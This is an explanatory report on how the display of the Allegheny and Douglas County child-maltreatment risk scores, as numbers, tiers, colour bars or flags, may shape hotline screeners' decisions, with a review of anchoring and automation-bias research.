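# How the display of a risk score affects child abuse hotline screeners

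## What does a child abuse hotline screener decide, and where does the score come in?

Child abuse hotlines in the United States take calls from people who suspect child abuse or neglect. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, put the number of such reports at more than 3.6 million a year and cited an estimate that agencies investigate 37 per cent of American children by age 18. Agencies do not investigate every report. A hotline worker known as a call screener decides, alone, with a supervisor or in a team, whether to screen a report in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without one). Screeners often decide without anyone having visited or spoken to the family.

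Since August 2016, screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have also had a statistical forecast to consult. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (the Allegheny tool) computes a risk score from government records on the people named in a report. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use. Douglas County, Colorado, adopted a similar model, the Douglas County Decision Aide. A county can show screeners such a forecast as a number from 1 to 20, a point on a colour scale, a tier such as "high", or a flag. The subject of this report is whether the choice of display affects the decision to investigate.

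### From the call to the decision

Suppose a nine-year-old comes to school hungry and tells his teacher that his mother is often drunk. The teacher is a mandated reporter, meaning the law requires her to report her suspicion. She can call the county's hotline or ChildLine, the state hotline, whose staff email the report to the county. A neighbour with the same worry could call without giving a name.

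The screener asks who is involved, how old they are, where they live, how they are related, and what the caller has seen or heard. The screener then checks records. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a consulting firm's evaluation, draws on interviews with 12 screeners and 8 supervisors in July 2016, just before the tool went live. Screeners said they checked the child welfare case system for every report to see whether the family had an open or past case. They could also use a second application, ClientView, to look up a person's contact with other services. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) lists mental health, drug and alcohol, and homeless services among these. Court and jail records were in other databases.

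Some screeners searched ClientView for nearly every report and others for fewer than half. A search usually took 10 to 15 minutes, but could take from one to several hours for a family with a long history. The county based its argument for a score on this inconsistency. One screener might give a father's recent arrest heavy weight while another, handling a different child's report, ignored the same fact, and the county had no way to ensure consistency.

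Under the county's procedure for the tool, the screener first gathers the information, then rates risk and safety, and only then runs the tool by clicking in the case system. Next, the screener consults the supervisor. Nobody may finalise a decision before generating the score.

Accounts differ slightly on who makes the screening decision. Before the tool was introduced, supervisors decided and screeners supplied the facts. Afterwards, according to Hornby Zeller Associates, screeners made recommendations, which supervisors approved or changed. Allegheny County's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) assigns the decision to supervisors alone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) says that screeners decide and need a supervisor's approval only to screen out the highest-scoring reports. These are probably all descriptions of one practice, in which the screener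 proposes and the supervisor signs off. This makes the effect of displaying the score hard to study, because two people see it and the final decision alone cannot show which of them it influenced, if either. The arrangement was different in the Colorado county where the field experiment in *Better Together* (2025) took place. There, a team decided in a meeting, and the score was available only in that meeting.

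### Which reports leave a choice

Pennsylvania law divides reports into two classes. Child Protective Services (CPS) reports allege abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, or severe neglect. The county must begin investigating these within 24 hours, and its screening staff cannot choose otherwise. General Protective Services (GPS) reports concern a risk of harm; Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) gives neglect, truancy and substance use by parents as examples. Screening staff decide whether to investigate GPS reports. The teacher's call about the hungry boy would be a GPS report.

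Staff can screen out a discretionary report, open a formal investigation, or carry out a field screen, which is a preliminary check on the child's safety. After a field screen, they decide whether to investigate. The rules introduced with the tool require a field screen when the allegations affect a child aged three or under, when a family has its fourth report in two years without an investigation, or when the child is schooled at home or online. Staff may also order one whenever they want to know more.

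Most reports fall in the discretionary class. In 2017 the hotline received 15,768 reports, of which 11,751, or three quarters, were GPS. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives 79 per cent for the same year, and the later evaluation gives 82 per cent for a period after the tool's introduction. The discretion is real, too: between April 2010 and May 2016 staff screened out 52 per cent of 116,436 GPS reports. (In a public brochure, Allegheny County (2022) states that it investigates all reports of maltreatment. Its own screening figures contradict this.)

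A displayed risk score can change the screening decision only for discretionary reports, because Allegheny County investigates all compulsory reports whatever the score. Researchers can therefore use compulsory reports as a comparison group. After the tool came in, for example, the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20 per cent among discretionary reports and by 18.4 per cent among compulsory ones, so the county attributes the drop to other changes in policy. But compulsory reports cannot be used to measure a change in the screening decision itself, because staff screen in all of them.

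If staff screen the teacher's report in, an investigator interviews family members and others. According to Allegheny County's *Report child abuse & neglect*, a page for callers, a caseworker sets out within two hours if the child is unsafe. After the investigation, the county may open a case for continuing services or take no further action. This investigation cannot put the mother on the state's register of abusers, because only a CPS investigation can do that. Removing the boy from home would require a judge. As of 2019, neither investigators nor courts could see the score, so its display could directly affect only decisions made at the hotline.

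If staff screen the report out, the family may get information about other services, but staff take no further action unless somebody calls again. Among children in discretionary reports from 2010 to 2014, 53 per cent of those screened out were reported again within two years, and 5 per cent went into foster care. Of those screened in, 45 per cent were reported again and 13 per cent went into foster care.

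Mistakes in either direction can do harm. Allegheny County identified 21 children who died or were critically injured through maltreatment more than 50 days after an earlier call about them, and the hotline had screened out 10 of those calls. But an investigation intrudes on a family and can stigmatise it, and the county accepts that unnecessary investigations do harm.

### What the score predicts

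The Allegheny tool forecasts placement, meaning the removal of a child from home into foster care within two years, assuming that the county investigates the report. Its first version, which ran from August 2016 to November 2018, also estimated the chance of a new report within two years if staff screened the current one out, and screeners saw whichever score was higher. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the second version dropped the extra forecast because repeated calls could reflect a custody dispute and were a weaker sign of serious abuse. The fault that led the tool to display wrong scores, discussed below, occurred while the first version was in use.

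Placement is a stand-in for what the county cares about. Deaths and near-deaths are too rare to model in one county, and a GPS investigation does not produce a very meaningful finding of whether maltreatment occurred. Placement is severe and leaves a record, and hotline staff do not decide it. If the developers had predicted something the staff controlled, a high score could have helped cause the outcome it predicted.

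Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on placements may predict what the child protection system does to families and not what happens to children. To address this, they used hospital data and found that children on high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury, compared with children on other reports. So the score is related to something outside the agency's own behaviour, though less strongly for black children, whose odds ratio was 1.41, than for other children, whose ratio was 1.89. The county's current web page describes the score as the likelihood of "harm" within two years. The technical reports don't support so broad a description, and a screener who took it literally would misread the score.

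The forecast is also far from certain for any one family. When a child whom a court later placed in care and a child who stayed at home are picked at random, the second version gives the placed child the higher score about 76 per cent of the time. Among investigated children with the top score of 20, about 55 per cent went into care within two years.

The tool calculates the score from records of past reports and cases, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health and, depending on the version, from public benefits records or birth certificates. The first version did not use the current allegation, so the score would have been the same whatever the caller said about the child. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that the tool might pick up long-term risk yet miss an acute incident that called for immediate investigation. The second version added 14 yes-or-no fields for the category of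 the allegation, such as neglect, truancy or caregiver substance abuse. It can therefore register that a call concerns a mother's drinking, but not how drunk she was or how her child looked that morning.

Screeners were already attending to the crisis in the call, and the developers intended the score to add information about what the county terms "long arc" risk, much as a hospital might warn a doctor that a patient is likely to be readmitted. The score and the call can therefore suggest different decisions without either being faulty. A family new to the county's records may get a low score on an alarming call, or no score at all, as happened with roughly one report in ten in the early period. Conversely, the materials for the Colorado experiment describe a child with a long history in the system who would probably score high but should not be investigated if the new allegation does not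 amount to abuse or neglect under state law. Allegheny's screeners complained to Hornby Zeller Associates that the tool could not take account of a family's present circumstances, such as services that were already helping.

### Following the score, and ignoring it

The score leaves out too much for a county to want its screeners to follow it every time. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, a screener may trust the tool as a measure of one kind of risk and still decide that something else matters more in a given case. How often screeners agree with the score is therefore a poor measure of how well they screen. The following terms distinguish the ways that using a score can go wrong.

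*Deference* is deciding as the display suggests without weighing the evidence in the case. A screener defers if they see a score of 19 beside the teacher's call and recommend an investigation without asking whether the hunger and the drinking justify one.

*Automation bias* is following a machine's output despite available information that it is wrong. It takes two forms.

- An *omission error* is a failure to act because the tool showed low risk: a screener closes the boy's report because the score is 3, although the teacher has just described a mother too drunk to look after him.
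- A *commission error* is acting because the tool wrongly showed high risk: a screener sends an investigator on the strength of a 19, although the file shows that the jail record behind it belongs to a man wrongly entered as the boy's father.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes. For example, a screener who has seen two plainly wrong scores might stop looking at the scores and miss a score of 20 that reflects a long and worrying history.

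Deference and automation bias overlap, but automation bias requires the score to be wrong, whereas a screener can also defer to an accurate score. A screener who does so will often make a sound decision without a good reason for it. This is hard to detect from decision records, because a screener who weighed the evidence carefully might have made the same decision. Deference is easier to detect when the score is wrong, because a screener who defers and one who weighs the evidence are then more likely to decide differently.

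Hotline screeners could rely on a score too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion), and existing research does not settle which is more likely. De-Arteaga and colleagues note in their review that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, such as pilots working out what is wrong with an aircraft, while most studies of algorithm aversion concern forecasts of human behaviour. Screeners do some of both, judging whether something has happened to a child and whether something will. Their working conditions do not settle the question either. Complex tasks and time pressure tend to increase reliance on a tool, and screeners have plenty of both. But being answerable to others tends to reduce automation bias, and a supervisor reviews screeners' work. Seeing the same error repeatedly also reduces reliance, and when Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed 18 screeners in early 2017,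 72 per cent said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate.

None of these conditions depends on how the score is displayed. This report asks whether the display itself changes what screeners do when the model, the family and the estimated chance of placement stay the same. Seeing a 17 might pull a screener's own estimate upwards, an effect called anchoring. Seeing the word "high" might lead a screener to decide before thinking the case through. A flag that only a supervisor can set aside changes the procedure as well as the display. No published study appears to have tested these effects directly by randomly assigning hotline screeners to different displays. The closest evidence comes from Allegheny, where screeners were shown a run of wrong scores. It bears on whether screeners follow the score they see, but the format did not vary.

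## What does the screener see on the screen?

When an Allegheny screener runs the tool, the software estimates a probability for each child on the report, converts each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, and keeps the highest rank. The screener sees either that rank on a scale or a label in its place, but not the probabilities. Each step discards information. The county has changed the steps since 2016, so the screen for the same family could have differed from year to year.

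### From a probability to a rank

The first version of the tool gathered more than 800 variables on the people named in a report but gave weight to only 112 of them. It used these to estimate each child's probability of placement within two years. According to Allegheny County, how to present the result was a matter "of considerable debate". The county and its developers settled on ventiles, which divide the estimates into 20 equal-sized groups.

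The developers ranked the children in past reports by estimated probability of placement and divided them into 20 equal groups, called ventiles. A new child's score is the number of the group that the child's probability falls in, from 1 for the lowest to 20 for the highest. A score of 20 means that the child's probability is in the same range as those of the riskiest 5 per cent of past children. A score of 10 means that between 45 and 50 per cent of the past children had a lower estimate, not that the child has a 50 per cent chance of placement.

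The score therefore depends on which past children the developers used. For the second version they used children reported between April 2010 and July 2014, and the mix of families has shifted since. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) applied one scoring formula to children reported in 2015 and 2016 and to children reported after October 2019. The tool's top risk category included 22 per cent of the earlier group and 25.4 per cent of the later one. Part of the later period was during the pandemic, which changed who called the hotline, so the shift may not have lasted. Still, a 20 on the screen compares a child with children reported some years ago, not with those reported this month.

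### One number for several children

A report often names several children, and each has a score. The screener sees only the highest. In the first version, which also forecast repeat reports, each child had two scores and the screener saw the highest of them all. Vaithianathan and colleagues give an example with two children:

| | Placement score | Repeat-report score |
|---|---|---|
| Older child | 12 | 15 |
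| Younger child | 7 | 11 |

The screener saw a score of 15 but could not tell from that number that it was the older child's, or that it ranked the chance of another call rather than the chance of foster care. The screener would also have seen 15 for a family with one child who scored 15 for placement and 3 for a repeat report.

A score of 15 out of 20 for a repeat report probably stood for a much higher probability than a 15 for placement, because the scores were ranks and repeat reports are more common than placements. The first version still compared the two scores as if they were on one scale.

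The maximum rule also pushes scores up for larger families. The scale was set so that 15 per cent of the past children used to build it score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one of three siblings would reach 18. Siblings share parents and records, so their scores tend to move together and the real effect must be smaller. It is still visible in the county's figures for the second version, where 24 per cent of reports, compared with 15 per cent of those past children, reached the score of 18 required for the high-risk category.

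One argument for showing only the highest score among the children is that the screener decides about a report, not about each child, and an average would lower the score of a child in danger who had two safe siblings. But a screener who sees an 18 cannot tell whether one child out of four has a high score or all four do.

### The first display: a thermometer, a class and an alert

In the first version, the screen showed the number with a graphic that Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) called a thermometer. Screeners did not find the graphic especially useful. The screen also showed a class of low, medium, high or "mandatory screen-in" beside the number. For the last class, the software added an alert with the same words, called the mandatory flag.

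The number, and the classes low, medium and high, came from the highest score on either forecast, but the flag came from the placement score alone. If a child had a repeat-report score of 20 and a placement score of 10, the screener would therefore have seen a 20 on the thermometer and no flag. If the placement score had also been 20, the screener would have seen the same number with a flag.

The county set the flag's threshold to catch as many children as possible who had been the subject of a review for a death or near-death. The flag caught 49 per cent of them. Many of those events had happened before the report or at the same time, so the county used them as a marker of high-risk families and did not claim that an investigation would have prevented them. The model supplied the ranking but not the cut-off, which reflects a decision by officials about which families mattered most to them.

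Before launch, the county applied the four classes to past reports and looked up what had happened next.

| Class | Share of reports | Placement within two years | Another report within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 41.8% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 54.8% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 22.3% | 46.8% |

No screener had seen a class for these reports, so the display cannot have influenced the outcomes. The "high" class had a placement rate of about one in eleven, which may be lower than a screener would guess from the word. Families in the high class were reported again more often than flagged families, because the high class included reports assigned to it on the basis of the repeat-report forecast. A screener who assumed that risk rose with each of the four classes would have been right about placement but wrong about further calls.

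### The second version: a label in place of the number

The second version dropped the repeat-report forecast in December 2018. One reason the developers gave was that reports with high scores on that forecast were "resonating less strongly" with staff as cases to investigate. The maximum rule still applied, but only to placement scores. In the county's example, the screener would see 12 instead of 15 if the rebuilt model ranked the children as before.

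The developers also redesigned the screen, partly to signal to staff that the model was new. For most reports, it now showed a number on a horizontal bar that ran from green at 1 to red at 20. Two groups of reports showed a label instead. The "High-Risk Protocol" label came with a line explaining that the risk was high and that the report included children under 16. The "Low-Risk Protocol" label came with a matching line about older children and the words "recommended screen out". Each protocol set a default decision, which a supervisor could override. The high-risk protocol replaced the mandatory flag, and the low-risk protocol was new.

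Besides changing the wording, the second version replaced the number with the label. In the first version, a screener with a flagged report saw both the alert and the number. A screener who sees "High-Risk Protocol" knows that the score is 18, 19 or 20 but not which, and risk varies within that range. For investigated reports under the protocol as a whole, Vaithianathan and colleagues give a two-year placement rate of 43 per cent in one passage and 47.6 per cent in a table, below the 55 per cent or so for children who scored 20.

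The county has since revised the boundaries. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince date a change in the low-risk protocol to 26 October 2019, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gives the rules in force in April 2024.

| What appears | Rule in April 2019 | Rule in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | Highest score 18 to 20, and a child aged 16 or younger | Highest score 18 to 20, and a child younger than 16 |
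| Low-risk label | Highest score 10 or below, and every child at least 12 | Highest score 12 or below, and every child at least 7 |
| Number on the bar | All other reports | All other reports |

(The 2019 rule did not match its own screen, which read "Under Age 16". A report on a single 16-year-old met the written rule and contradicted the displayed text.)

Suppose the two children in the county's example are ten and eight years old, and their scores stay the same. In 2017 the screener would have seen a 15. In early 2019 the screener would have seen a 12, a little past the middle of a bar running from green to red. Under the 2024 rules the screener would see "low-risk protocol", with the decision already set to screen out. The family's records are identical in all three cases. The first change comes from the choice of forecast and the second from the choice of boundary.

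With labels, a small difference in score or age can also change what the screener sees. A report that scores 17 produces a number near the red end of the bar and no recommendation. A report that scores 18 and includes a ten-year-old produces a label and a default, even if the two children's probabilities are just either side of a cut-point. Under the 2024 rules, a score of 12 produces the low-risk label for a seven-year-old but only the number for a six-year-old.

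Screeners rarely see the reddest part of the green-to-red bar, because a report scoring 18 or more is shown with its number only when every child on it is at least 16.

The low-risk label also separates families with similar rates of later placement in care. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince sorted reports into five categories: low-risk protocol, low, medium, high and high-risk protocol. Among investigated children, 2.65 per cent of those in the low-risk protocol went into care within 180 days, against 2.77 per cent in the low category. Among screened-out children, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27 per cent. The investigated groups are small (339 and 541 children), and screeners' choices shaped which children the county investigated. Still, there is no sign here that families with the low-risk label faced less risk of placement than families in the low category. This is unsurprising, since the label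 depends on the children's ages as well as on the score.

### What the county shows now

The April 2024 description is the latest detailed public account of the display. It includes pictures of three screens, one for each protocol and one for reports outside both. It attributes scores from July 2019 onwards to a third version of the model but does not specify whether the look of the screen changed too. In October 2026 the county's public web page did not describe the screen, and there appears to be no public documentation of the current display.

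The display may have changed, because in 2024 the county was considering showing several scores for different outcomes instead of one. That would partly reverse the 2016 decision to have the first version calculate two forecasts for every child but show only one.

### A dial and a chart in Douglas County

Douglas County's teams began using their tool in February 2019. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) reproduce the screen in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The left side shows the child's score, with a dial marking its place between 1 and 20. A chart in the middle shows the percentage of children at each score whom the model expects to go into care, and highlights the percentage for the child's own score.

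The Douglas screen thus shows information that Allegheny's omits, but in the meetings that Eiermann and colleagues recorded, the teams discussed the number and never the percentages.

The chart shows that the risk of placement rises unevenly with the score. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of placement within two years, while children who scored 20 had a 35 per cent chance. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, scored past reports and found that 0.3 per cent of investigated children with a score of 1 went into care within two years.

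The steps on the scale add very different amounts of risk. The seven steps from 1 to 8 add less than 5 percentage points in total, an average of under 0.7 per step, while the twelve steps from 8 to 20 add at least 30 points, an average of 2.5 or more per step. This comparison is rough because the 0.3 per cent is an observed rate and the other figures are forecasts. A child with a 20 has two and a half times the score of a child with an 8, but at least seven times the risk. Most of the increase probably comes near the top, since Eiermann and colleagues note that predicted rates differ only moderately in the middle of the scale.

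When an event is rare, equal steps in a ventile score don't correspond to equal steps in risk. Most children have a small chance of placement and a few have a large one, so each group at the low end contains children with nearly the same probability, while a group at the high end has to span a wide range to collect its 5 per cent. A child who scores 6 may have almost the same risk as one who scores 3, while a child who scores 20 may have a much higher risk than one who scores 17. A dial with evenly spaced marks doesn't show this, and neither does Allegheny's bar, where the colour changes in step with the rank. A score of 10 sits at the midpoint between green and red, but its placement rate is unlikely to be close to halfway between the rates for 1 and 20.

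The same score also means different things in the two counties. A score of 20 corresponded to a 35 per cent chance in Douglas County and a rate of about 55 per cent among investigated children in Allegheny County. This is partly because the developers set Douglas County's cut-points using data from the whole Denver area. Douglas is a wealthy suburb of Denver with a poverty rate of 3.7 per cent, so its children receive more low scores than an even spread would give. A Douglas score of 20 puts a child in the top 5 per cent of this larger and poorer region, rather than the top 5 per cent of Douglas children.

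The Douglas tool uses the same maximum rule as Allegheny's, but the county gave it no flag or default. Staff learned in training that the tool would not dictate a response. A high score could still have consequences, because the county planned for two managers to review high-scoring reports that teams wanted to screen out. The review would not appear on the screen, but a team that knew of it might treat a 19 much as an Allegheny screener treats a label.

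### Tiers in other tools

Risk tiers are the oldest and most widespread format in child welfare. About two thirds of American states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a set of assessments that caseworkers fill in by hand. Its family risk assessment sorts families into low, moderate, high and very high risk.

Before launching its tool, Allegheny County compared it with this assessment, using a published test on California families under investigation. In that test, children were removed from home within 18 months in 2 per cent of low-risk cases, 4 per cent of moderate, 9 per cent of high and 13 per cent of very high. The county then used its placement model to divide its own past reports into four groups of the same relative sizes. From the lowest-risk group to the highest, the removal rates over two years were 2, 6, 16 and 36 per cent.

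The county offered this as evidence that its model separated families better, and the longer follow-up explains only some of the gap. For the question of display, it matters more that "very high" meant 13 per cent in one tool and 36 per cent in the other, although the two groups were the same relative size. A later California study widens the spread. According to a summary by Allegheny County Department of Human Services, half of the children whom Structured Decision Making rated very high went into foster care, against 75 per cent of an equally large group picked by an algorithm. The samples and follow-up periods differ between the studies, so the figures are not a ranking of tools, but they do show that the same tier name can stand for very different levels of risk. A screener who moved from one agency to another could read the same two words and misjudge the risk by a factor of five.

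Allegheny's green-to-red bar is a continuous gradient with a number on it, not a set of colour bands. A county could easily replace the number with a red, amber or green light, but no published description of the Allegheny, Douglas or Structured Decision Making tools includes such a screen. The entry for colour bands in the table below is therefore partly hypothetical.

### What each format keeps, hides and adds

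All five formats can start from the same probability. The last column lists what each format adds that the model did not estimate. Evidence is needed to determine whether screeners respond to these additions.

| Format | Documented example | Keeps | Hides | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventile | Allegheny's number; Douglas County's dial | The child's rank among past children, to within 5 per cent | The probability, and the unequal size of the steps | An appearance of equal steps |
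| Percentage | Douglas County's chart, beside the score | The estimated chance of placement, comparable between counties if the outcome and follow-up match | How the child ranks against others, unless a chart shows it | An appearance of precision about one family |
| Colour band | None found; Allegheny's gradient comes closest | A rough position on the scale | Differences within a band, and the rate that each colour stands for | A warning or a reassurance |
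| Tier | Low, medium and high in Allegheny's first version; Structured Decision Making | The order of the groups | Differences within a tier, the cut-offs and the rates | A word with an everyday meaning of its own |
| Flag | Allegheny's "mandatory screen-in", later its two protocols | Whether the report crosses a threshold | How far past the threshold it lies, if the flag replaces the number | A recommended decision, and in Allegheny a default that takes effort to change |

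## What is anchoring, and how could it be told apart from sensible use of a score?

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to shift towards a number or category seen beforehand. A screener who raises their estimate of risk after seeing a high score may be anchored, but may also be learning from the score, which summarises records they may not have read. Most laboratory experiments avoid this ambiguity by using a number that contains no information about the question.

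### The wheel of fortune

In the best-known experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

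People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. Similarly, a screener's first impression of a call could act as an anchor before any score appears.

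### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon. In one version of the theory, they stop at the edge of the range they find plausible. A screener who thought a family belonged somewhere between 8 and 14 would stop at 8 after seeing a 3, and at 14 after seeing a 19. But many of the scores screeners see will be plausible, and Englich (2006) points out in *Blind or Biased?* that insufficient adjustment cannot easily explain why plausible anchors also have an effect, since people have no reason to adjust away from them.

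The main rival explanation is *selective accessibility*, or selective recall. On this account, people consider whether the anchor could be right and recall facts that fit it, which then come to mind more easily when they form their own estimate. The screener handling the teacher's call about the hungry boy would think of the mother's drinking after seeing a 17, but might think of the boy's good school attendance after seeing a 4.

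Screeners who adjust too little may read the evidence fairly and still give a rating too close to the score. If they instead recall selectively, the score affects how they read the evidence, and the reasons they give a supervisor will fit the score.

Failed replications have cast doubt on both explanations. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the findings on which the selective recall theory rests, and some researchers now regard that theory as refuted. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a failed attempt to confirm a finding related to the adjustment theory, that warning people about anchoring changes how far they adjust.

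Other researchers explain anchoring differently. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) attributes some of it to a reluctance to make adjustments that seem extreme. Under *scale distortion theory*, an anchor changes how people use the answer scale without changing their beliefs. If that is right, a screener might rate a family 13 instead of 9 while thinking the same of it, and the decision to investigate might not change.

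### Judges, prosecutors and dice

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) examined anchoring in people whose numerical judgments have consequences. In one experiment, German judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

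Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the next experiment junior lawyers set the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to produce a three or a nine. The lawyers who threw the higher number still gave longer sentences, although 79 per cent of the group said afterwards that the demand was irrelevant to their decision.

Another experiment tested selective recall. Legal professionals saw the sentencing demand and then, before choosing a sentence, sorted words on a screen into incriminating and exculpatory. Those who had seen a high demand sorted the incriminating words faster than those who had seen a low one, as the theory predicts.

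Englich's review reports that judges with more experience of criminal cases were as susceptible to anchoring as those with less, but felt surer of their sentences. The judges' confidence was unrelated to how much the anchor had affected their sentences.

Englich and her colleagues' study of defence lawyers is closer to the hotline, because a second person acts on the first person's recommendation. They gave defence lawyers a rape case and a prosecutor's demand of 12 or 34 months. The lawyers who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client, though none reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. Judges then saw the prosecutor's demand and one of these lawyers' recommendations. Their sentences also moved towards the prosecutor's demand, mainly because of the defence recommendation. In Allegheny County, the supervisor sees the score and the screener's recommendation.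 If the score has already influenced the screener, it could affect the supervisor both directly and through the recommendation, which the supervisor might mistake for an independent opinion.

### What replications and meta-analyses have found

The evidence for anchoring has held up well. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 legal studies with a total of 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group that saw no anchor. It was 0.91 in studies without one, probably because many of these compared a high anchor directly with a low one. The researchers found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor alter the effect, so Englich's conclusion that expertise makes no difference may be too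 strong.

A much larger analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes from many fields. The average difference between high and low anchors was 0.825 standard deviations, and it remained large after corrections for publication bias. Results varied greatly between studies. According to the preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, the effect was weak or absent in several circumstances:

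- the anchor was a random number
- the anchor measured something other than the quantity people were estimating
- people merely saw the number and did not compare it with anything
- people knew a lot about the subject.

The researchers also ran a new experiment with 1,968 people. Knowledge and a mismatch between the anchor and the answer again affected the size of the anchoring effect, but payment for accuracy did not. They found that mental load mattered, but a replication in FORRT's catalogue found that it did not, so it is unclear whether a busy hotline shift would make screeners more susceptible to anchoring.

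The finding about random numbers suggests that a risk score would have more effect than a throw of the dice. Some of that extra effect would be justified, because only the score is evidence.

### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a way to measure anchoring on the same scale for any question. A calibration group first gives estimates without seeing an anchor. The researchers then use the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors, which they show to other people.

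The usual measure is the *anchoring index*, which divides the difference between the two groups' typical estimates by the difference between their anchors. Suppose a county asked screeners to rate the same call from 1 to 20. Screeners shown a score of 6 rate it 9 on average, and those shown 16 rate it 13. The index is

(13 − 9) / (16 − 6) = 0.4.

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means ratings moved as far as the number did. In the example, each extra point on the display adds 0.4 points to the average rating.

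*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges considered a demand for a sentence of either 12 or 34 months, made by a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The judges who considered 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer. Dividing 8 by 22, the difference in months between the two demands, gives an anchoring index of about 0.36.

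Some papers use the same name for a different calculation. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) divides the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower figure means stronger anchoring. If a screener sees a 6, the correct rating is 16 and the screener answers 9, this index is 3/10, or 0.3. The paper reports stronger anchoring when people saw the anchor before the background information (0.51) than when they saw it afterwards (0.68), which is relevant to when a county should display its score. The result needs caution because the paper gives an effect size of 0.52, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.8.

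An anchoring index describes a group, so a county should not use it to grade individual screeners. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that tests do not reliably measure an individual's susceptibility.

### Advice from a machine

Rastogi and colleagues brought cognitive biases into the study of AI-assisted decisions in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. It measured the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A pathologist who says 30 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 50 and settles on 40 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The average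 was 0.51.

The paper calls this a moderate degree of anchoring. But if a pathologist and an AI system are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best strategy is to average their estimates, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. The same figure could therefore result from bias or good practice, depending on how accurate each of them is.

The study also used a statistical model to estimate how the final estimate depended on the pathologist's own estimate and the AI's. The coefficients were 0.57 for the pathologist's estimate and 0.41 for the AI's without time pressure, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. Under time pressure, the pathologists still gave their own estimate slightly more weight, but the gap was narrower. This comparison is only suggestive because the coefficients come from separate models. The pathologists had committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's, so the AI's number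 was not their starting point. Allegheny's procedure is similar, since screeners rate risk and safety before they run the tool.

### A score can change how much risk matters

A screener has to estimate the risk to a child and decide how much weight to give that risk against the harm of an unnecessary investigation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) investigates whether showing people a risk score changes how they weigh risk as well as how they estimate it.

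Green and Chen recruited 2,140 members of the American public online. Half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and half considered whether to refuse applications for government home improvement loans. Within each setting, some participants saw a risk score and others did not, and some estimated the risk while others made the decision. Green and Chen separated these tasks because asking deciders about risk would have drawn their attention to it. To approximate what the deciders believed about the risk in each case, they used the average estimate from people who had seen the same display.

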